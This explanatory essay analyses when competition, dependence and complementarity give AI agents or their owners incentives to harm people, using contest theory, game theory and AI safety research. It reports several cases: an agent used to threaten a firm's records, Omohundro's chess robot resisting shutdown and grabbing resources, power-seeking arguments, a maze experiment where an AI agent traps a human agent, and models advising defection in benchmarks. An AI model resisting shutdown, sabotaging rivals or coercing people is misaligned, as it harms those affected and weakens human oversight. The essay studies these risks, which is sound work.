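# How competition, dependence and complementarity between AI agents and humans shape incentives to harm

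## What do competition, dependence and complementarity mean, and when does a relation create an incentive to harm?

An AI agent is a software system, usually a language model with tools and memory, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Companies use agents to write code, filter mail and moderate comments. This work brings agents into relations with people and other agents. An agent may compete with somebody for the same customers, depend on a person for a password that only that person can supply, or complement an engineer, so that the two get more done together than either would alone. Sociologists, psychologists and biologists studied relations like these long before AI agents existed. Much of their work also applies to AI agents, because it concerns the situation two parties are in and requires few assumptions about what the parties are.

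Whether a relation gives one party a reason to harm the other depends largely on competition, dependence and complementarity. Two parties compete over a resource or outcome when one's gain is the other's loss. A party's dependence on another is how much it would lose if the other withdrew and it turned to its best alternative. Two parties are complementary when they produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. The opposite of complementarity is substitution, where one party's work replaces the other's, so having more of one makes the other less valuable.

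Most pairs worth worrying about are competitors and partners at once, though people often use these words as if a pair could be only one or the other. A numerical example shows how a pair can be both.

### One agent and one firm

Suppose an AI agent working alone produces 40 a month for its owner, and a firm working alone produces 30. Together they produce 100, which is 30 more than their separate outputs combined. That extra 30 is the value of their complementarity. If they split it evenly, the agent's owner gets 55 and the firm gets 45, each 15 more than they would get alone. Either side would lose 15 if the other left, so they are equally dependent.

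Now another company offers the owner 50 for the agent's time. The pair still produces 100, but on the old terms the owner would lose only 5 by leaving, while the firm would lose 15, so the owner can ask for more. The surplus over what each side could get elsewhere is now 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, and splitting it evenly gives the owner 60 and the firm 40. An offer above 70 would end the partnership, because the firm could match it only by keeping less than the 30 it makes alone. The even split is a convention, and parties with unequal power may divide the surplus differently.

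All three relations were present throughout. The 30 exists because the agent and the firm are complements. The owner's share rose because the outside offer made the owner less dependent. The 5 that the owner gained came out of the firm's share, so the owner and the firm compete over the division even though both want the partnership to continue.

Each property can also vary while the others stay the same. Two buyers' agents trying to get the last concert ticket compete, but neither depends on the other. A student who lives on a parent's allowance depends on the parent, although the two produce nothing together. If ten identical firms were willing to pay the agent's owner 55, complementarity with the original firm would still be worth 30, but the owner's dependence on that firm would be zero.

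### Where the distinctions come from

In psychology, the main source is interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut began to develop in 1959. *Functional Interdependence Theory* (Balliet, Tybur and Van Lange, 2016) builds an evolutionary account on the basic structures that Kelley and Thibaut set out in 1978. The theory describes a situation by six features: correspondence of interests (the degree to which what is good for one person is good for the other), mutual dependence, power, how well each person knows what the other wants, how far present actions affect future outcomes, and coordination. Power is separate from mutual dependence because one person may control the outcome for both. Complementarity has no exact counterpart among the six and comes from economics.

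Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between these features. Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues, in *How do people think about interdependence?*, found that people could reliably tell situations apart on five of the six, including mutual dependence, power and conflict. Righetti, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Fostering Attachment Security*, asked 278 people in Dutch couples, seven times a day for a week, about the last situation they had been in with their partner. Situations in which both partners wanted the same thing eased people's insecurity about the relationship, while situations of mutual dependence undermined the security of people who were already anxious about it. These opposite effects suggest that shared interests and mutual dependence are separate properties. The findings are self-reports about romantic life, so they support little here beyond the claim that the dimensions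 are distinct.

The most useful single rule comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that researchers treated power as something a person has, when the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He placed it in the relation. On his account A's dependence on B grows with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and shrinks as A finds other ways to reach them. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson then equated the two:

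P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. This power is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather refuse. Emerson gave the example of an employee who depends less on an employer when other jobs are easy to get. The outside offer reduced the agent's owner's dependence on the firm in the same way. At the old shares, the firm had 15 to lose and the owner 5, which gave the owner a power advantage of 10. At the new shares, each has 10 to lose.

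Emerson thought lopsided relations were unstable because an advantage encourages its holder to use it. He derived four ways to restore balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, which for the firm would mean scaling the project down. It can find another source, which would mean hiring another agent. It can get the stronger party to care more about the relation, which would mean offering the owner something nobody else has. Or it can cut off the stronger party's alternatives, which would mean eliminating the rival offer. Emerson had coalitions in mind for this last operation, but the firm could also sabotage the company that made the offer, which would harm an outsider because of an imbalance between two other parties.

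Biologists classify relations between two species by whether each helps or harms the other. In mutualism both gain, in competition both lose, and in predation and parasitism one gains and the other loses. This classification is useful, but it doesn't show how much each side gains or loses. The agent and the firm form a mutualism both before and after the outside offer, since 60 is more than 40 and 40 is more than 30, so the classification misses the 5 that changed hands. In computer science, Cristiano Castelfranchi and colleagues defined one artificial agent as dependent on another when it has a goal it cannot reach alone and the other can perform the missing action. Davide Grossi and Paolo Turrini later restated this kind of dependence in terms of game theory.

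None of this amounts to an agreed taxonomy for AI. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked researchers to develop one, with measurable descriptors of the relations between AI systems that go beyond "cooperative" and "competitive". They worried that a war between AI systems could leave people with an environment they cannot survive in, and that an unexpected coalition of AI systems could take control away from people. Cooperation among AI systems can therefore be dangerous, and friction can arise even between agents with the same goals. In their example, Alice insists on reviewing a newsletter before Bob sends it out. She may share all of Bob's goals but distrust his judgment, or she may trust it completely and want others to know that she approved the text. Critch and Krueger suspected that descriptors drawn from observing current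 systems would not apply to the next kind of system, and suggested that game theory or economics might provide a more reliable basis.

Progress since then has been modest. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) adds competition, and confrontation as its extreme form, to the four modes of engagement (passive, deterministic, assistive and cooperative) listed in a 2023 survey of 291 papers on people's interactions with generative AI. It also points out that a single system can fall under several modes at once, depending on which people are considered. A self-driving car assists its passenger but competes with taxi drivers, and a coding agent assists a senior engineer but competes with the junior developers who would otherwise do the work. This improves on the earlier list, which considered only the user. But the new list still omits dependence, and it includes no quantities,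 which are needed to determine whether one party gains by harming another.

### Worse off than what?

To harm someone is to leave them worse off than some baseline. One possible baseline is the no-interaction baseline, which is how well off a party would be if the other did not exist. For the firm this is 30. Another is the disagreement point, which is how well off a party is if bargaining with the other fails. Without complications, the firm's disagreement point is also 30, because it goes back to working alone.

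A firm's disagreement point can fall below its no-interaction baseline. The firm may have let its own staff go, so that without the agent it would now make only 15. Or the agent may be able to do damage. In the case without an outside offer, suppose the agent holds credentials to the firm's systems and its owner threatens to wipe the firm's records, at a loss of 40 to the firm, if the talks fail. If the firm believes the threat, its disagreement point drops from 30 to −10. The owner's disagreement point is 40, so the surplus to divide is 100 − 40 + 10 = 70, and an even split gives the owner 75 and the firm 25. The firm has gained 35 relative to its disagreement point, but it has lost 5 relative to the 30 it would have made had the agent never existed. Although both parties agreed to the arrangement, it is no longer a mutualism, a relation that leaves both parties above their no-interaction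 baselines.

Defending a deal because both sides accepted it means judging it against the disagreement point, which a threat can lower. The no-interaction baseline also has a weakness. If the agent's owner quits without warning and the firm's payoff falls from 45 to 30, the firm is where it would have been without the agent, so by that standard nobody has harmed it. But a firm that had signed contracts because it expected 45 would consider itself harmed.

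### Four routes to harm

An agent or its owner might have reason to harm somebody in order to take some of their money, data, computing power or customers. This is competition in the plainest sense, and this incentive disappears when the victim has nothing worth the trouble of taking.

Removing an obstacle or a threat is different, because the gain comes from stopping the victim from acting, and the victim may own nothing of value. The victim might be a rival bidder, or a supervisor who could switch a system off.

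A coercer threatens harm to gain the victim's compliance. This requires leverage, the ability to withhold something the victim needs or to harm them in some other way. By Emerson's rule, the victim's dependence on the coercer is one source of leverage. The coercer's motive comes from its own dependence on the victim, since it gains nothing by threatening someone whose cooperation is worthless to it. A dependent agent therefore has a reason not to remove a person it needs and, if it has leverage, a reason to coerce them.

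The remaining route is neglect of side effects. The party that causes the harm gains nothing from the harm itself, only the effort or expense saved by not avoiding it. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, described a decision about whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. Air quality and residents' comfort may not matter to a machine that does not breathe, while more charging points would let it operate more freely. Residents could lose the park even though no one wished them harm. Because the party gains so little from neglect, a small penalty can be enough to change its decision, which is rarely true of theft.

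### When harm pays

An incentive to harm is how much more an actor would gain from a harmful action than from the best harmless one, whether or not the actor takes it. Suppose the owner in the example could have the agent copy the firm's customer list, worth 20 to the owner, and then leave. Before the outside offer, that yields 40 + 20 = 60, against 55 for staying, so the incentive is 5. After the offer, it yields 50 + 20 = 70, against 60 for staying, so the offer makes the owner richer but also raises the incentive to 10. In both cases, the incentive equals the value of what the owner can take minus the owner's dependence on the firm, which is what the owner forfeits by ending the partnership.

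That calculation assumes that the theft ends the partnership and that the firm cannot retaliate in other ways. If the firm never finds out, the owner loses nothing by stealing, and the incentive is the full 20. Dependence therefore restrains harm only to the extent that the harm puts the relation at risk. Because the definition compares harm with the best harmless option, anything that makes peaceful dealing more profitable also lowers the incentive. Trade is one such option, and by the principle of comparative advantage it can benefit even a party that is better at everything.

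Harm can also come back on the one who does it by slower and less direct paths. Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024), in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, gathered all such feedback into one number, the stake *s* that an actor has in somebody else's fortunes. Let *a* be the direct effect of an act on the actor and *r* its effect on the recipient. Then the act pays, compared with doing nothing, when

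*a* + *s* × *r* > 0

The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which describes when natural selection favours helping relatives at one's own expense, but it uses the stake in place of genetic relatedness. Suppose an act gives the actor 10 and takes 20 from the recipient. The actor benefits on balance whenever its stake in the recipient is below 0.5. An actor with a stake of 0.3 is better off when the recipient thrives, other things being equal, but still gains from this act. Stewart and colleagues call that selfishness and distinguish it from spite, where the actor accepts a loss to hurt someone. Spite can benefit the actor only if its stake is negative enough that the other's loss eventually brings it a gain. Stakes also change with context. Two footballers have a positive stake in each other when they play for the same club and a negative one when their countries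 play each other.

Stewart and colleagues argue that many human conflicts arise from misperception, when nobody has a real incentive to fight. Suppose some members of a group are good for the actor (a stake of 0.5) and the rest are bad for it (a stake of −0.5). If the actor believes that only a fifth are good, it sees an average stake of −0.3, and giving up as much as 3 to inflict a loss of 10 on a random member seems worthwhile. If seven tenths are actually good, the average stake is 0.2, and an actor that gives up 3 to attack loses another 2 on average from the harm it does, for a total loss of 5. Stewart and colleagues show that judging individuals instead of groups can end such conflicts when the misperception is large enough.

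### Payoff tables

So far only one side has had a choice. When both sides do, game theory shows the possible outcomes in a payoff table. For example, suppose two companies' trading agents, A and B, share a marketplace, and each can either attack the other's orders or leave them alone. In each cell, the left number is A's payoff and the right number is B's.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
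| A keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is a dominant action for A because A gets more by attacking whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which neither side can gain by changing its own action alone. The only one here is for both to attack, which gives each side 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. A's incentive to harm is 2 if B holds back (5 − 3) and 1 if B attacks (1 − 0).

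If each 5 becomes a 2, perhaps because the marketplace fines attackers, peace becomes the best reply to peace. Attack is still the best reply to attack, so there are two equilibria. The game is now a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for both but only if each trusts the other to cooperate. Neither side has an incentive to harm a peaceful partner any more, but each still has one to harm a partner it believes is about to attack. The misperceptions that Stewart and colleagues describe could therefore start a fight here too.

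In a Nash equilibrium, the players are fixed. Critch and Krueger point to program equilibrium for cases where someone can replace a player. Each side submits a computer program to play for it, and the pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither side, having seen the other's program, has reason to replace its own. In their example, a business owner, Alice, hands a search-optimisation firm the layout of her blog, then the headlines, and finally the writing. The incentive was to replace her as the writer, though no one attacked her at any stage. An ordinary payoff table would leave this incentive out because it treats Alice as a permanent player.

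### Whose payoff, and who acts on it

The payoffs in a table have to belong to someone. Yang and Zhai expect most AI agents to act as proxies, so a conflict between two agents will reflect the opposed interests of the people they act for. For example, an agent that buys up tickets for its user harms other buyers because the user wants the tickets. The exception they give is an agent built to ensure its own survival, which would compete with people for itself. They think such designs are unlikely to predominate because they would have little economic use and carry considerable risk. That is an assumption about what people will choose to build. It also leaves out an agent that was built as a proxy but learned a goal slightly different from the intended one, so that neither its owner's interests nor a drive to survive explains its payoffs.

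Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include the interests of the people it affects. An agent may serve its owner faithfully and give no weight to anyone else. If its goals do give weight to other people, the effect resembles that of a positive stake, with the advantage that it does not depend on the harm also affecting the agent.

Even a correct payoff table describes only an incentive. An agent's disposition is what it tends to do in a given situation, and this can differ from the incentive in either direction. An agent may pass up a profitable theft because its training made it unwilling to steal, or because it never considered stealing. It may also do damage by mistake that profits no one. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collects studies in which the strategic choices of language models varied with the context of the game, and one simulation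 in which agents began in zero-sum competition and gradually learned to cooperate. Many of these studies used models from the GPT-4 period, so the reasoning errors reported in the paper are a poor guide to current systems. The paper's more general claim is that a model enables behaviour without determining it, and that one has to observe agents in the situations where they work.

Selection can turn an incentive to harm into a disposition to harm. An owner who keeps the agents that earn the most and discards the others is selecting for any behavior that raises earnings. If sabotage raises earnings and goes unnoticed, the owner may end up with agents disposed to sabotage without having asked for them.

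## When does competition make it pay to harm a rival?

Most competition does no wrongful harm. A bakery that sells better bread takes customers from the bakery across the street. The second baker is worse off, but the customers chose freely and nobody sabotaged his business. Likewise, a freelancer who loses a job to an AI agent that writes cleaner code is worse off but hasn't been wronged.

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, uses "effort" for spending that raises a competitor's own chance of winning and "sabotage" for spending that lowers a rival's. John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, used sabotage in the 1890s when he sent men to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. Male satin bowerbirds also sabotage their rivals, by wrecking other males' decorated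 bowers.

Sabotage in this sense need not be wrongful. It includes a soup company advertising that its rival's soups contain monosodium glutamate, and a politician exposing an opponent's lies, which may help voters. The arithmetic below concerns when a competitor gains by damaging a rival, while whether the damage is wrongful depends on the means.

### What sabotage costs and what it buys

In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of a contest, each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and nobody gets their effort back. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that economists use the model for research races, advertising and elections.

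Suppose two companies' agents compete for a contract worth 100, and each spends 25. Each has a 1/2 chance of winning and an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. Spending more would not help, because an agent that spent 30 would win with probability 30/55, for an expected payoff of about 24.5. Spending 25 is therefore the best harmless option.

Now suppose one agent can spend another 5 to halve its rival's effective effort, perhaps by corrupting the rival's test data. The rival still spends 25, but only 12.5 of it counts. The saboteur's chance of winning rises to 25/37.5, or 2/3, and its payoff rises to 66.7 − 30 = 36.7. Its incentive to harm is about 11.7.

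With a contract worth 20, each agent does best to spend 5, for a payoff of 10 − 5 = 5. The same sabotage again raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, but the payoff falls to 13.3 − 10 = 3.3. In both contests, the sabotage costs 5 and raises expected winnings by a sixth of the prize, so it pays only when the prize is above 30.

A penalty raises that threshold. If the saboteur has a one-in-five chance of getting caught and the fine is 50, the expected penalty is 10. A sixth of the prize must now exceed 15, so the threshold rises to 90. Sabotage still yields a net gain in the contest for 100, but only of 1.7. A fine of 75 would raise the threshold to 120 and remove the incentive there.

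A fixed fine deters sabotage less as the prize grows, but taking the prize from a cheating winner is a penalty that grows with the prize. If the organiser catches one saboteur in four and takes back any prize they won, a saboteur with a 2/3 chance of winning keeps the prize with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. An honest contestant has the same chance without spending the 5 that sabotage costs, so sabotage loses money however large the prize is. This only works if the organiser can take the prize back, which may be impossible when the prize is a lead in a market or a technology.

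Victims can also punish saboteurs if they know who attacked them. Chowdhury and Gürtler report laboratory experiments in which the threat of retaliation discouraged sabotage. They also cite Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014), who found that destruction may escalate when people can retaliate against retaliation.

If both agents can sabotage, rather than just one, the contest for 100 becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Sabotaging adds 11.7 to an agent's payoff whether or not its rival does the same. But when both sabotage, the damage cancels out, their chances are even again, and each ends up with 20 instead of 25. An agent that stays honest while its rival sabotages gets only 8.3. The customer may lose too. If only one agent sabotages and both know this before they choose their effort, the contest is uneven, and each does best to cut its effort from 25 to about 22.

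People in real contests respond to prizes and penalties roughly as this arithmetic suggests. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that after Spanish football raised the reward for a win, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. In 2009 a change in judo's rules let fighters commit one obstructive act without penalty, and Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter found more such acts at that year's world championship than at the one in 2007. Chowdhury and Gürtler, who review both studies, note that nearly all the field evidence comes from sport, because sabotage elsewhere is rarely recorded.

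People sometimes sabotage rivals for reasons other than money. Charness, Masclet and Villeval paid people a fixed wage regardless of output and told them how they ranked. When given the chance, some spent resources on spoiling other people's work, even though this left them financially worse off.

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when firms pay workers according to how they compare with colleagues, narrower pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour but also weaken the incentive to work hard. The same trade-off applies to a company that runs several AI agents on the same task, keeps the best one and discards the rest, because this creates a contest with a very wide gap between winning and losing.

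### Why more rivals can weaken the motive

In a contest between two, the saboteur gains whatever the victim loses, but with more contestants the other rivals share that gain even though only the saboteur spends anything on the sabotage. Konrad (2000) concluded in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon for this reason. The table shows the results when one contestant in the contest for 100 spends 5 to halve a single rival's effective effort.

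| Contestants | Effort by each | Gain from sabotage | Gain minus the cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 3.6 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 2.2 | −2.8 |

With five contestants, the three bystanders each gain 2.2 without giving anything up, so each would want the victim sabotaged but would prefer that someone else do it.

The protection weakens if a saboteur can hit many rivals at once. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) models peers who evaluate each other's work and proves that each additional act of sabotage is worth more than the one before. In the contest with five contestants, halving the rivals' efforts one after another adds 2.2, then 2.8, 3.6 and 4.8 to the saboteur's expected winnings. If each act cost 3, attacking one rival would lose money, but attacking all four would cost 12 and bring in 13.3. An agent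 that can damage every rival through one shared marketplace or software library might pay the cost only once. In an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), sabotage reduced the output of all opponents together, and the number of contestants did not affect how much people sabotaged.

A saboteur usually gains most by targeting the strongest rival, because beating the others is no use if the strongest one still wins. In judo, higher-ranked fighters are sabotaged more often. Capable contestants therefore have a reason to hide their ability. Gürtler and Münster showed that contestants may hold back in the early rounds of a long contest to avoid becoming the target later.

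A saboteur may also be a member of the competing group. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) models contests in which a group's victory is good for some of its members and bad for others. For example, a worker's firm might be bidding for a contract to automate that worker's job. Suppose two firms are bidding, and the member of each who most wants to win values winning at 100. In the model, every equilibrium without randomising then involves some sabotage if the largest loss a member would suffer from their firm's victory, multiplied by the effectiveness of sabotage, exceeds 50. A worker who stands to lose 60 meets this condition if sabotage is as effective as honest work, but not if it is half as effective. People who expect an AI system to replace them can therefore have an incentive to obstruct it. How many would act on that incentive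 is an empirical question that the model cannot answer.

### Goals that have nothing to do with people

Two sides compete only if they want the same thing. Omohundro (2008) argued that even an AI system with strange goals would want some of what people have. His example was a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program it to do these things, because it would need to stay on to win games and more computing power would help it win more.

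In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general version of the argument, now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever else they want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists resources, influence over other agents and the preservation of one's existing goals among them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that time, space, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. People need these too, so an AI system and a person may compete for them even if their goals are entirely different.

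The argument is strongest for open-ended goals. An agent trying to prove as many theorems as possible can always use another computer, while an agent trying to prove one theorem needs far less. Even an agent with a limited goal may have some use for more computers, since it could keep checking its proof forever to raise the probability that it is correct. But each further check adds less, so the agent gains less from taking somebody else's computer. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) suggested that if nobody can make AI reliably safe, designers might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources.

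Philosophers have since questioned how far agents would pursue power just because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent may therefore find power useful without pursuing it, or pursue some power without disempowering humanity.

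The usual reply is that training may fail to produce an agent with such scruples. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that cases like this come from very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because although it suggests that the model can identify what people would object to, a reply to a hypothetical question doesn't show what an agent with real tools would do when harm would serve its goals.

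Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical case for the thesis is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified example, an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or go through a door and choose between two others. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six different orders. In four of them the highest reward lies behind the door, so "most" goals favour staying on.

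Thorstad objects that this result depends on how one counts the states. If the single off state is replaced with ten harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the highest reward falls in one of those ten states in ten cases out of twelve. If agents really behaved this way, designers could make them safe by adding such states. If an intelligent agent would treat all ten states as the same thing, the number of states is weak evidence of what it will do. In any case, an actual agent acts on the goals it has, so how it would have acted under a reshuffled version of those goals matters only if training could easily have produced that version.

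Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker form of the thesis. He assumes an agent that has randomly drawn goals and maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes). On some definitions of power, such an agent is more likely to choose a position that gives it more power. But many positions cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

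Which of two positions gives an agent more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first position, where it can reduce the chance of the bad outcome to 0 instead of 1/6. An agent that only wants one particular outcome prefers the second, where it can get that outcome with a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

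The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than having absolute power, and being close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence better predicts the behaviour of agents with a real chance at near-absolute power than that of agents in a world with many centres of power, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. Contest theory supports the same conclusion. A race between two AI systems for control of everything would have few contestants and an enormous prize. A fixed fine would deter neither, and nobody could take the prize away from the winner.

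### Does one agent's power come at another's expense?

Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself also has reason to take it from others. Power need not be zero-sum. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza together, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each of them can get any pizza they like. Once people want different things and stop deferring to each other, one person has the power to get a result only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

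In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, worked with Simon Suo on computer experiments to look for this kind of conflict. Two agents moved around a 31-cell maze. One represented a human and learned first. The other represented a powerful AI and then learned its best response to the human agent's behaviour, which stayed fixed. Harris drew many pairs of goals, one for each agent, with no statistical connection between the two. For each arrangement of the agents in the maze, he calculated how much future reward each agent could expect on average across those goals.

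Arrangements that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". For example, the human agent did best when it stood at a junction and the AI agent was stuck in a dead end.

At first the agents could pass through each other. When Harris barred them from occupying the same cell, agents that planned only a short way ahead came into less conflict, because both did better by keeping apart, but agents that planned further ahead came into more. The AI agent could now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and the positions that let it do so were among its most valuable. This option appeared rather abruptly as Harris lengthened the planning horizon.

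The design favours conflict in two ways. The rewards in the maze depended on where both agents stood, so one agent's move could reduce the reward the other could expect, even if they never touched. The human agent also could not adapt to the AI agent, so it could never counter what the AI agent did. Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They show that unrelated goals can produce a conflict over position, and that blocking a rival can become valuable to an agent that plans far enough ahead. How often this would happen outside a small maze is unknown.

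### Outbidding people without attacking them

An AI system that needs land, energy or computing power can often buy it. People who wanted the same resources may then be worse off, even though nobody attacked them.

Suppose a town has 100 units of electricity a month. At a price of 10 the households buy all of it, and each increase of 1 in the price makes them buy 2 units less. Then a data centre running AI agents arrives and wants 40 units at any price up to 40. The price has to rise to 30 before the households give up that much. They now pay 1,800 for 60 units instead of 1,000 for 100.

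The data centre gains nothing from the households' loss, and its own bill would fall if they found another supply. Penalties for sabotage don't apply because there is no sabotage. Building a new power station or reserving some electricity for the households would help.

Whether the households end up worse off also depends on who owns the power station. As consumers, they lose 1,600, counting the higher price and the value to them of the electricity they give up. The station's revenue rises from 1,000 to 3,000, so if its costs don't change, the owner could compensate the households in full and keep 400 of the extra revenue. If the households own the station, they gain overall, but if they don't and nobody compensates them, they end up below their no-interaction baseline.

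An obedient agent with a rich owner can raise the price of electricity just as much as the survival-driven machines that Yang and Zhai describe. The buyer's motive matters when the purchase is meant to deprive a rival. If a company rents computers it has no use for so that a competitor can't train a model and is less likely to win, that is sabotage, even if the company pays the market price.

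## Do AI agents behave worse when they compete?

Contest theory can identify when a competitor would gain by harming a rival, but not whether an AI agent would do so. Researchers have tested this mostly by putting language models into games, debates and simulated worlds. In many of these experiments, the models behave worse under competitive pressure. But different models behave very differently in the same situation, and changing a few words in the instructions can affect their behavior as much as competition does.

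A controlled test would give an agent the same task with and without a rival and change nothing else. Most of these experiments also make other changes, such as threatening the agent's survival, so it is hard to tell how much of the bad behaviour comes from competition.

### The same dilemma, different advice

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In one, the model advises the defence minister of a mid-sized country, who must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival country makes the same choice. Both countries would be better off with limits than in an arms race, but each would gain most by speeding up while the other holds back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast advised speeding up.

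Other scenarios are stag hunts or one of four other games. In Chicken, each side does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but if both stand firm, both face disaster, as when two drivers head straight for each other and neither swerves. In a coordination game, the two sides mainly need to make the same choice. In the battle of the sexes, they also need to match but prefer different choices, as when two companies need a common technical standard but each would rather use its own. In the no-conflict game, the same actions are best for everyone.

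Each model chose for both sides without either side seeing the other's choice, so in effect it played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the choices produced the largest combined payoff.

| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
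| Stag hunt | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Chicken | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Coordination | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| No conflict | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average across all the scenarios is 0.61, which gives the paper's headline failure rate of 39%. That rate depends on the mix of games, and nearly a third of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas.

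The scenarios in each row are the same for every model, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.02 in the prisoner's dilemma reflects the models' dispositions rather than their incentives. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general capability and its score. Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time, scored 0.09, while Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from Meta, scored 0.77. They also used a language model to classify the written reasoning of four models. Reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was poor.

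Agents can fail to cooperate because of distrust as well as rivalry. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by betraying a cooperative partner, yet the models reached the best outcome only 57% of the time. In the marketplace example with fines, cooperating is the better choice for an agent only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas, although only the prisoner's dilemma rewards betraying a cooperator. Gemini 3 Flash did better in stag hunts, as one would expect from a player that follows its own payoff and trusts its partner.

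A low score doesn't always mean that anyone did harm. In the battle of the sexes, two people flipping coins would make the same choice half the time, so the average of 0.47 is about what chance would give. The two sides failed to agree without talking to each other. The perfect score in the no-conflict scenarios suggests that the models understood what they were reading, but it is weak evidence of good behavior, because a selfish adviser would have done just as well and there were only 28 such scenarios.

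Cobben and colleagues also used a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to write the tests. It matched risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository to games, wrote the scenarios and graded them, which left 1,535 of the 1,816 scenarios. Two people then sorted 30 of the scenarios into game types and agreed on 26, so readers can mostly recognise the games. But the scenarios are much tidier than real disputes. The minister in the weapons example ranks all four outcomes and calls gaining an edge over a rival that holds back "my best outcome", so a model that advises him to speed up is following his stated preferences.

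For the same reason, the model with the highest score isn't necessarily the best adviser. If Claude 4.5 Opus advised one minister and Grok 4.1 Fast advised the other, the first country would usually accept limits while the second sped up, which is the first minister's worst outcome. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

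### Training models on what wins

The models in those scenarios faced each dilemma once and did not learn from it. In a market, competition can also change the models, because developers have reason to train them to do whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this kind of training with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

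The model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or story. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. In another variant, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. Afterwards, the larger GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false claims and other harmful content.

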